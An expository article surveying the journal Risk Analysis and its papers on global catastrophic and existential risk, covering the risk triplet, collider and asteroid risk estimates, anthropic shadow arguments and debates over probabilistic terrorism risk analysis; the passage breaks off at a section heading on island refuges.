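# The journal Risk Analysis and its papers on global catastrophic risk

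## The journal and its definition of risk, from 1981

*Risk Analysis* is a peer-reviewed journal about assessing, managing and communicating risks, chiefly those to human health, safety and the environment. It belongs to the Society for Risk Analysis, an international scholarly society with nearly 2,000 members in universities, government, industry and consulting, according to the society's *About SRA* page. Most of the journal's articles deal with fairly ordinary dangers such as toxic chemicals, contaminated food, floods and failing infrastructure. But since the 2000s it has also published a small body of work on much larger disasters, including human extinction, extreme pandemics and AI systems taking over the world.

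In early 1979 Robert Cumming, a scientist in the biology division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, began asking colleagues in Europe and the Americas whether risk research needed its own journal. Deisler and Schwing (2020), in *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000*, recount that a steering group met in Washington that October and worried that scientists would lose control of the journal if a publisher owned it. The group therefore founded the Society for Risk Analysis to own the journal. The society's certificate of incorporation is dated 28 August 1980, and the first issue came out in March 1981. Plenum was the first publisher, the society moved the journal to Blackwell in 1999, and Wiley publishes it today.

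Cumming edited the first three volumes. Curtis Travis, also of Oak Ridge, then ran the journal until 1999, when Elizabeth Anderson, a founding member of the society, took over. In early 2008 the society welcomed Michael Greenberg as the new editor-in-chief in its *RISK newsletter* (2008). He held the post until 2013, according to his employer, Rutgers University. The present editor-in-chief is Tony Cox, a risk consultant in Denver. The society's *Editorial Staff* page lists him above nine area editors, whose subjects range from microbes to risk perception. The society's *Call for Papers for a Special Issue of Risk Analysis* describes double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, as the standard process for regular submissions.

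Two recent issues give a fair idea of the journal's usual subjects. In *Risk Analysis*, Volume 46, Issue 3 (March 2026), Kenneth Mundt and William Thompson examine why health agencies disagree about whether formaldehyde causes leukaemia, although they all rely on the same ten or so epidemiological studies. Other authors in the issue compare schemes for detecting aflatoxin, a mould toxin, in the Dutch dairy supply chain, or look for the point at which engineers can no longer lower the calculated risk that an earthquake damages a reactor core. In *Risk Analysis*, Volume 45, Issue 12 (December 2025), Focker and colleagues apply cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares projects by their cost per unit of benefit, to hepatitis E in Dutch pork. Their model estimates about 70 cases a year, with a total loss of 21 years of healthy life, and they find that control measures on pig farms would cost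 between €0.5 million and €7.5 million per year of healthy life saved. On those figures, no measure is worth its cost unless it also works against other pathogens. The March issue also contains the second half of a special issue on AI, which Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Second Volume of the Special Issue*.

### Catastrophic risk as a field of research

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms human civilisation worldwide. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed one person in five would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that lasted indefinitely could also count as existential, even if few people died when it was set up.

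The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. "Global catastrophic risk" came into common use through a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, whom the Society for Risk Analysis lists on its journal's editorial board. The book's definition uses the phrase "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" but sets no threshold for "serious". In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) call it the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest.

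Jehn and colleagues also searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that mentions either term, and found 3,437 in July 2024. Yearly output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They then grouped documents that share references and discarded groups unrelated to the subject, which left ten clusters. AI was the most common topic, followed closely by climate change. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom wrote about 60% of the literature.

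No journal serves the whole field. The only two that Jehn and colleagues discuss for that role are *Futures* and *AI & Society*, which stand out in the overall count but each cover only one or two clusters. That doesn't settle how much *Risk Analysis* has contributed, because a search for two phrases misses any paper that estimates the deaths from a biological attack without using either of them. Jehn and colleagues say the relevant literature is much larger than the one they counted. *Risk Analysis* is prominent in at least one narrower area. The scoping review *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics* covers 66 articles from 35 journals. *Risk Analysis* published six of them, and no journal published more.

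### The risk triplet

The society has always found "risk" hard to define. Deisler and Schwing describe a committee, set up in 1985, that considered as many as 13 definitions and by March 1987 had concluded that its members would not agree on one. The journal had already published, in its first issue, the definition that many risk analysts still start from. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two consultants who worked on nuclear safety, gave it in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (pages 11 to 27).

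Their starting point is that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer to the first is a scenario, s_i. The answer to the second is its probability, p_i, and the answer to the third is a measure of the damage, x_i. One scenario with its probability and its damage makes a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

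R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose, for example, that a warehouse stores fertiliser near a town, and an analyst lists four accidents that could happen there in the coming year. At most one of these scenarios can occur.

| Scenario | Probability (p) | Deaths (x) | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift accident | 0.100 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Fire | 0.020 | 10 | 0.025 |
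| Explosion inside the site | 0.004 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Explosion that reaches the town | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The first three columns are the triplets. To get the last column, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Only the worst scenario kills 1,000 people, so the last entry is 0.001. Two scenarios kill at least 100, so the entry above it is 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005, and so on up to 0.125, the chance of any death.

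These values form a staircase that descends to the right when plotted against the number of deaths. Kaplan and Garrick then draw a smooth curve through the steps, because each scenario is a category (there are many sizes of fire) and damage can take any value between the steps. They call this the risk curve. Analysts usually draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes, since the range of interest may run from one death to many thousands.

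Kaplan and Garrick object to treating the table's expected value as the risk. The expected value is the sum of each probability multiplied by its deaths, here 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.7 deaths a year. A second warehouse with an 85% chance of an accident that kills two people has the same expected value, but the two sites pose different problems. The second needs better safety training, while the first might need to move. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence".

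The risk curves for two designs can cross, so that one design is worse for small accidents and the other for large ones, and neither risk is simply bigger. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can force a ranking by assigning a value to each level of damage and taking the average, but they warn that this loses a great deal of information. Anyone who wants to compare spending on extinction with spending on, say, pig farms has to accept that loss to get a ranking.

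They are equally wary of the phrase "acceptable risk". They argue that a risk is never acceptable in isolation, only as part of the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks. In *Ten Most Important Accomplishments in Risk Analysis, 1980–2010*, Greenberg, Haas and colleagues (2012) add three practical questions to the original three: how to prevent or reduce the consequences, how to improve recovery, and how to keep officials and the public informed. Recovery from extinction is impossible, so managing that risk depends entirely on prevention.

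### Uncertainty about a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick address where the probabilities in the table come from, and how far to trust them, by distinguishing frequency from probability, two words that people often use interchangeably. A frequency, in their usage, is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the number of explosions per thousand years at warehouses of this type. A probability is a degree of confidence. To set the scale, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and a probability of 0.632 means that degree of confidence.

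An analyst can therefore be unsure about a frequency and describe that uncertainty with a probability distribution over its possible values. The triplets then become {(s_i, p_i(φ_i), x_i)}, where φ_i is the frequency of scenario i and p_i(φ_i) is the distribution over it.

Two analysts might estimate the frequency of the explosion that reaches the town. One has records from thousands of similar warehouses and is nearly certain that it happens once in 1,000 years. The other has almost no data and thinks the odds are ten to one that the true figure is once in 10,000 years rather than once in 100. The second analyst's average is 10/11 × 0.0001 + 1/11 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, which is also once in 1,000 years. Both would fill in the same table and draw the same curve, even though the second is close to guessing.

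The fuller definition distinguishes them by replacing the single curve with a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. For a given number of deaths, the analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency is no higher than the 90% curve shows. At 1,000 deaths, the second analyst's 90% curve would show a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and the 95% curve would show 1 in 100, so a reader who looked at only one of them could be badly misled.

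### Events that have never happened

This approach was developed for machinery that fails often enough for engineers to count the failures. An analyst filling in a row for an unprecedented event has difficulty with every column.

The first difficulty is the list of scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick knew. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear accidents, had complained that no written list could include the infinite number of possible accidents, so the danger lay in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the analysis of every alternative has the same gap, so it cannot count against reactors alone. This is fair, but less convincing when a new technology is compared with an old one that has a long record, because the unknown part may not be the same size for both.

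Their other reply is to add a row, scenario s_(N+1), labelled "other", for everything not on the list. Its frequency can be estimated like any other scenario's, because the fact that it has not happened yet is always one piece of evidence. If it had happened, it would already have its own row. They do not explain what to enter for its consequences, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The tool they use for the frequency is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

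p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here p(φ) is the analyst's confidence in a frequency φ before seeing the evidence E, and p(E | φ) is the chance of seeing that evidence if φ were correct. Dividing by p(E), the overall chance of the evidence, makes the revised probabilities add up to one. For a turbine failure at a nuclear plant, Kaplan and Garrick use general engineering knowledge, the plant's own record, and the records of similar plants.

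A record with no events still carries information. Suppose the second warehouse analyst watches 100 years go by without an explosion in the town. A quiet century had about a 37% chance if the true frequency is once in 100 years, and a 99% chance if it is once in 10,000. The odds in favor of the lower frequency rise from ten to one to about 27 to one, and the average frequency falls from 0.001 to about 0.00045. If the choice had instead been between once in 10,000 years and once in a million, the quiet century would have had a 99% or a 99.99% chance, and the odds would hardly have moved. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, makes the same point with laboratory mice. If 100 mice receive a low dose of a chemical and none falls ill, the true illness rate is probably low, but the experiment cannot show which of the many possible low rates is correct.

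For very rare events, the answer depends mostly on the analyst's initial beliefs. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same assessment. In practice, experts on unprecedented events often disagree about which model to use and which probabilities to put into it, a condition known as deep uncertainty. The fact that an event has not yet happened does little to reduce this disagreement. Analysts also have no histories of similar planets to use as they would use the records of similar plants.

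Kaplan and Garrick let x, the measure of damage, be almost anything, including several quantities at once, such as lives and property. In drawing the curve, they assume that it ends at a maximum possible damage. This assumption can be hard to reconcile with data on even quite ordinary hazards. In the March 2026 issue, Gürkan Sin fits a statistical distribution to the casualties of 39 ammonium nitrate accidents between 1916 and 2022, and finds a tail so heavy that the fitted distribution has no finite mean. Its shape parameter is about 1.13, and any value of 1 or more has this effect. An analyst can still get a usable average by capping the possible death toll, and Sin's adjusted averages are between 1.5 and 19 times higher than the average of the recorded accidents.

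For extinction, the choice of what x measures matters more than how the curve is fitted. If x counts deaths among people now alive, the curve stops at roughly eight billion, and a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. If x also counts people who would otherwise have lived later, extinction would be far worse, and the curve has no obvious upper limit.

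## Estimating and valuing human extinction, 2000 to 2016

### Collider safety and the size of an acceptable risk

In 1999 several newspapers and magazines asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. The physicists who investigated focused on "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might fuse with ordinary nuclei and keep growing until they had consumed the planet. Two groups replied that theory all but ruled this out, and that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at very high energies for billions of years without destroying it. From the Moon's survival and the observed rate of exploding stars, the groups calculated upper limits on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years of operation. One group's main limit was 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million, which it called "safe and stringent".

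In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, about one in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, and if society is averse to risk, a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. These numbers are upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. Kent objected that both groups had at first presented the limits as reassuring on their own. One group withdrew that claim after Kent's criticism and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

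Kent then looked for a risk limit consistent with existing policy. Britain's radiation authority would not accept a yearly risk above one in a million for an accident that might kill about five people. A disaster that kills everyone has the same expected number of deaths at a probability of roughly 10^-15 a year. Counting the roughly 10^17 people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to about 10^-22.

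Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial risk smaller than the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity, roughly 10^-9 a year. Kent is not persuaded, because a company that killed 10,000 people a year against their will could hardly defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

Kent concedes that the benefits of physics might justify a looser limit than 10^-15. The stricter figures are also hard to apply, because a safety analysis gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. If even one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious mistake, a calculated risk of 10^-22 is almost no guide to the real risk.

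### The price of an asteroid defence

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, asked what it would cost to make extinction less likely, using a system for deflecting asteroids as the example. Matheny assumes that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, which gives 1.6 × 10^16 future life-years. Matheny puts the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million, which agrees with the figure Kent quotes for a ten-kilometre asteroid. A system that halved this risk would save, in expectation, 1.6 × 10^16 × 0.0000005 = 8 billion life-years. If the system cost $20 billion, each life-year would cost $2.50, compared with at least €500,000 per year of healthy life for the measures against hepatitis E on Dutch pig farms.

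Almost all of those 8 billion life-years lie in the remote future, so the price per life-year depends heavily on how much future years count. Economists often discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At a constant 1%, an endless future counts as much as about 100 undiscounted years, and at 5%, about 20. Each undiscounted year adds 5,000 expected life-years (10 billion people times one in two million), so the price per life-year is $4 million divided by the equivalent number of undiscounted years.

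| How the future counts | Equivalent years at full weight | Expected life-years saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million years, no discounting | 1,600,000 | 8 billion | $2.50 |
| Declining discount rate | about 28,000 | about 142 million | $140.65 |
| 1,000 years, no discounting | 1,000 | 5 million | $4,000 |
| Constant rate of 1% | 100 | 500,000 | $40,000 |
| Constant rate of 5% | 20 | 100,000 | $200,000 |

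A declining discount rate starts at an ordinary level and falls over time. Economists sometimes use one when they don't know which constant rate is right, because the lowest candidate rate dominates the average in the long run.

The case for a constant discount rate is weaker for lives than for money. Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them, but that is no reason to think a year of their lives will matter less. At 5% a year, one life-year today outweighs 131 life-years a century from now. Kent notes that the British radiation guidelines already rule out such discounting, since they give future people at least as much protection as people alive today.

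The 1,000-year row is harder to dismiss. If all other dangers together gave humanity a one-in-1,000 chance of dying out each year, its expected future would be about 1,000 years, and the asteroid system would cost $4,000 per life-year without discounting. So anyone who thinks humanity is in great danger from other causes should value asteroid defence less. But the system isn't wildly expensive on any row of the table. If only people now alive counted, and each had 40 years left, it would cost $100,000 per life-year, before including the benefit of stopping smaller impacts.

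*Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, disputes the plausible view that asteroids are the best understood of the catastrophic risks. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids arrive but not how many people would survive an impact, so the probability of a catastrophe is less certain than it looks.

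### Would humanity recover from anything less?

Many people have used calculations like Matheny's to argue that preventing extinction deserves priority over preventing lesser disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic version of this argument in 1984. He argued that if later generations count, going from 99% of humanity dead to 100% is a greater loss than the deaths of the first 99%. The argument holds only if the surviving 1% would eventually repopulate the world.

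Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested that assumption against three standard models of population. They suppose that the last dollar governments spend on each danger already buys the same benefit for people now alive. A donor who cares equally about all generations should then judge each danger by the percentage of all present and future lives it would remove, divided by the percentage of present lives it would remove. For extinction, this ratio is 1. For a plague that kills a quarter of humanity, it is close to 0 if the population soon recovers, but 1 if every later generation is a quarter smaller.

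In the model named after Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population, so it recovers from a disaster. If social norms determine how many children people want, the population probably doesn't recover, since there would be fewer people having families of the usual size. The third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, treats children as an economic choice. A disaster that kills people but spares their farms and factories raises wages, which makes time spent raising children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the eventual loss of population can be proportionally larger than the initial one. If the disaster destroys the same proportion of people and capital, the population stays smaller by that proportion permanently.

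This work does not change Matheny's $2.50 figure, but it undermines the claim that only preventing extinction can be so cost-effective. On some of these models, an ordinary life-saving programme could do as well. However, that result holds only if the causes of fertility stay much the same for a very long time. It is hard to believe that today's family norms would hold a population down for even 10,000 years, and Alexandrie and Eden ask readers to treat their estimates with considerable caution.

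### The anthropic shadow

Analysts estimate the probability of hazards such as giant volcanic eruptions largely from the geological record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, published in the journal in 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this record is biased, because observers can only find a past that their ancestors survived, however dangerous their planet is. The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

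Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Let P be the probability that such an eruption happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humans survive one. If there was no eruption, humans are certain to exist now. If there was, they exist with probability Q. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a past eruption, given that humans exist:

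P(eruption | humans exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. If there were 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500 of them and kill everyone on 450. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50 would have had an eruption. That is one in 11, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one, here 5.5, the overconfidence factor. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that the historical record is no guide to the probability of a catastrophe that nobody could survive.

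This bears on collider safety. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collider could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would destroy the Earth and eventually much else. They were reassured that cosmic rays of far higher energy had not done so in 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no one would have survived to observe such a collapse. They recommend using evidence from elsewhere. For example, telescopes can count asteroids directly, and an earlier study used the ages of planets to limit the rate of such a collapse to less than one in a billion per year.

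The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it is applied to the wrong problem. The factor of 5.5 describes what someone who already knew P should expect to find in the record, whereas an analyst has to estimate P from the record.

Suppose geologists divide the past into 11 equal periods and find an eruption in just one. For simplicity, let the true chance per period be either one in two or one in 11, with Q still 0.1. Among planets whose people survived all 11 periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But people are about 280 times as likely to have survived if the chance is one in 11. Taken together, the evidence favours one in 11, the frequency in the record, by about 72 to one.

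The same thing happens in general. The probability of finding k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

(n choose k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The factor Q^k does not depend on P, so the expression is highest when P equals k/n, the observed frequency. Ćirković and colleagues give this formula, in different notation, when they extend their model to a series of disasters.

The remaining dispute is whether human survival counts as evidence that eruptions are rare, given that nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas compares two fishing trips. In the first, someone uses a net with six-inch holes, catches only big fish, and learns nothing about small ones. In the second, the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, so the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Human survival resembles the second net because a low rate of eruptions makes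 it more likely. A Martian historian, whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, would treat survival as evidence, and an Earthling who knows the same facts should surely do the same.

Some philosophers will disagree, because they think people should first set probabilities as if they did not know who they were, and then update when they find out. On some versions of that view, the total number of people in a history affects its probability. Thomas admits that this is controversial, but says people should not have to settle it before reasoning in the ordinary way about coin tosses. That seems right, and if so, the geological record is about as useful as it seemed before 2010.

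Humanity's survival record provides usable but weak evidence about extinction risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Even the lower limit is more than 1,000 times Matheny's figure for asteroid risk, and it covers only natural dangers.

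### Methods for events without statistics

By 2013 researchers and official commissions had published a fair number of estimates of the overall risk of human extinction, many of them high. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, concluded that none of these estimates rested on a rigorous method suited to the purpose. They compared the available methods, from asking experts for a number to Bayesian networks, which break the event into linked causes and assign probabilities to the links. In other methods, experts give a range instead of a single probability, or read extinction scenarios before they answer. They judged each method by how much work it takes, how visible its inputs are, whether policymakers would believe it, and how accurate it has been in other fields.

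They recommend using several methods together. Beard, Rowe and Fox later endorsed most of their recommendations in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Combining methods helps when they go wrong in different ways, but much less when the same few experts supply the numbers for all of them. Nobody can check which method works best on extinction itself.

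Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, considers fringe theories that are probably false but predict disaster with high probability. Safety studies usually start from an established theory and look for rare ways in which things could go wrong. If a fringe theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of being true and implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, it adds a risk of one in 20,000, which is 50 times Matheny's asteroid figure. Ćirković thinks such cases are more common than people assume, partly because of cognitive biases and the way science works as a social institution, but offers no simple rule for handling them.

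The argument is hard to use without a rule that justifies counting some speculative possibilities and leaving out others. There are many improbable theories, and some will predict disaster if an experiment does *not* go ahead. Kent made a related point about colliders, whose discoveries might have a tiny chance of saving enormous numbers of future lives.

The November 2012 issue also contains *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, in which Paté-Cornell (2012), an engineer and professor at Stanford, complains that people in industry and government use these two phrases as excuses for waiting until an accident happens. A "black swan" is an event that nobody could have imagined, so the uncertainty comes from ignorance. In a "perfect storm", familiar events coincide, and the uncertainty comes mostly from chance. Paté-Cornell thinks true black swans are very rare. Stanford's press release, *How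 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), gives the AIDS virus as one of the few examples. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 was not a black swan, because earthquakes in 869 and 1611 had sent similar waves into the same area and the plant's designers ignored them.

Paté-Cornell's alternative is probabilistic risk analysis, which breaks a possible accident into steps, assigns each a probability and combines them. The analyst works out what a system needs to function, how each part can fail, and which failures tend to occur together. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if a flood that disables both occurs once in 1,000 years, the plant loses them about 11 times as often. The model also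 includes human error, much of which Paté-Cornell traces to how managers train and reward their staff. Since the numbers will never be good enough to predict a particular accident, the analysis should also lead people to watch for near misses and other early signs.

Paté-Cornell also addresses the two warehouse analysts who gave the same average frequency, although one was close to guessing. Standard decision theory merges ignorance and chance into a single probability, so it would treat their sites alike. A decision-maker may reasonably be "ambiguity averse", meaning willing to pay extra to avoid the site about which less is known. For extinction risks, where nearly every estimate is a guess, ambiguity aversion could matter more than the average.

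Asteroids suit the engineering approach because astronomers can count them and physicists can model their impacts. After a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, Paté-Cornell's group built a probabilistic model that simulates the whole range of impacts over 100 years (Reinhardt, Daniels and Paté-Cornell, 2014, *Probabilistic Analysis of Asteroid Impact Risk Mitigation Programs*). Reinhardt, Chen and colleagues (2016) object in *Asteroid Risk Assessment* that average casualty figures give decision-makers little to act on when impacts are so rare and destructive. Kaplan and Garrick had earlier made the same objection to expected values, which Matheny had used to price the asteroid hazard.

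### Two research communities

Researchers on human extinction and established risk analysts have had some direct contact. Seth Baum, a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, organised sessions on catastrophic risk at the society's meetings and later wrote for the journal about large language models. The circle was small, and Ćirković and colleagues thank both Baum and Matheny for their help with the anthropic shadow article.

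Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, nevertheless argue that the most influential approach to existential risk neglects lessons from risk assessment in other fields. The two worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres that had done most to establish the subject. They call the approach "techno-utopian" and say that it combines a hope of transcending human biology with the belief that the best future is the one with the most total well-being. They argue that most people alive would not share these values, and that the values are built into the field's definitions and so affect which risks look important. They want researchers to study how extinction might happen using current methods of risk assessment, and to keep that work separate from the ethics of whether extinction matters.

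The journal's own articles support part of this charge. The anthropic shadow paper relies on Bayes' theorem and a few invented numbers, and has little in common with Paté-Cornell's fault-by-fault analysis of a power plant. The charge of hiding values inside definitions applies less to Kent and Matheny. Cremer and Kemp cite Matheny for an estimate of 10^16 future beings, as an example of the huge numbers on which the techno-utopian case depends. The similar figure in the asteroid calculation counts years of life, not people. But a reader who cares only about the next 1,000 years can use that limit in Matheny's calculation and get $4,000, and one who rejects Kent's concern for future generations can stop at 10^-15.

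## Biological attack, pandemics and island refuges, 2010 to 2025

### Can analysts assign a probability to an attack?

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. It applied probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers first developed for nuclear reactor accidents, to deliberate attacks. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the assessment and advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries, for instance using exercises in which a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) lists the failure to do this and unnecessary complexity among the assessment's main shortcomings. The department responded by commissioning a technical note from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt and by polling leading risk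 analysts, including John Garrick, co-author of the risk triplet.

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues defended the method in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. Its main tool is the event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack. Every branch has a probability that depends on the branches before it. Suppose analysts think a group has a 10% chance of attempting an attack this year, a 40% chance of choosing a particular city if it does, and a 25% chance of succeeding there. That path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.01. The analysts multiply it by the expected deaths and add up all the paths. In its shortest form, the method is a formula:

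Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the damage from a successful attack. Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between judging these probabilities and judging those of natural hazards or engineering failures, because all of them depend on what the analyst currently knows.

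Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can use the analysis to choose an attack. Gerald Brown worked at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and Tony Cox is now the journal's editor-in-chief. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

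Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks and wants only to succeed, however many people die. Everyone agrees that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both.

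A simple analysis predicts attack B with certainty, so the defender should put everything into defending against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. The table gives the expected deaths for the simple analysis, for an attacker who can research B, and for one who can research both attacks and picks A if both would work.

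| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| All at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Defending B alone is best only if the attacker learns nothing. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out might reasonably choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means splitting the defences. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, known as robust optimisation.

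They also draw a more doubtful conclusion from the example, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because only then is there a chance, of 28%, that no attack happens. But every attack that goes ahead succeeds. Without defences, the probability of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who knows nothing. In this example, the attacker's research makes attacks less likely but increases expected deaths.

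Another of their examples shows how past success rates can mislead a defender choosing which defences to strengthen, because the rates can reflect the attackers' skill as well as the type of attack. In invented records, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, but elite attackers carried out nearly all the type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
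|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, so if better defences against A push attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

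Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox responded that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also disputed Ezell's evidence that forecasts of political crises are accurate, which cited a US military system whose standards called for 80% accuracy. An evaluation of that system found that crude models could come close to the standard largely by predicting that each country would go on as before, a method that misses every new outbreak of conflict.

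I think most readers would agree that Brown and Cox have the better argument about the formula, but they don't show that probabilities are useless against terrorists.

The figure of 180,000 deaths in the first table comes from assigning probabilities to what the attacker's research will reveal. A more careful event tree could include that step, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model it. Their examples are an argument against giving each target a single fixed probability of attack.

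Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, then at the US Military Academy, had offered an alternative in the journal's January 2010 issue. In their "defender-attacker-defender" model, the defender moves first, perhaps by choosing which vaccines to stockpile. The attacker then picks the attack that best serves its goals, and the defender responds. An analyst solves the model backwards, finding the best response to each attack, then the attack the attacker would choose given each stockpile, and finally the stockpile that leads to the least damage. The model still uses probabilities for matters of chance, such as whether an attack succeeds. According to a press release, Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), the three still wanted to use probabilistic risk analysis to judge attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the likely damage.

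To use the model, analysts must guess what attackers want instead of what they will do, which may be no easier. A group that seeks publicity might choose a different target from one that seeks deaths. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, later applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to a single problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material, to compare the methods' assumptions and results.

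### Islands as refuges

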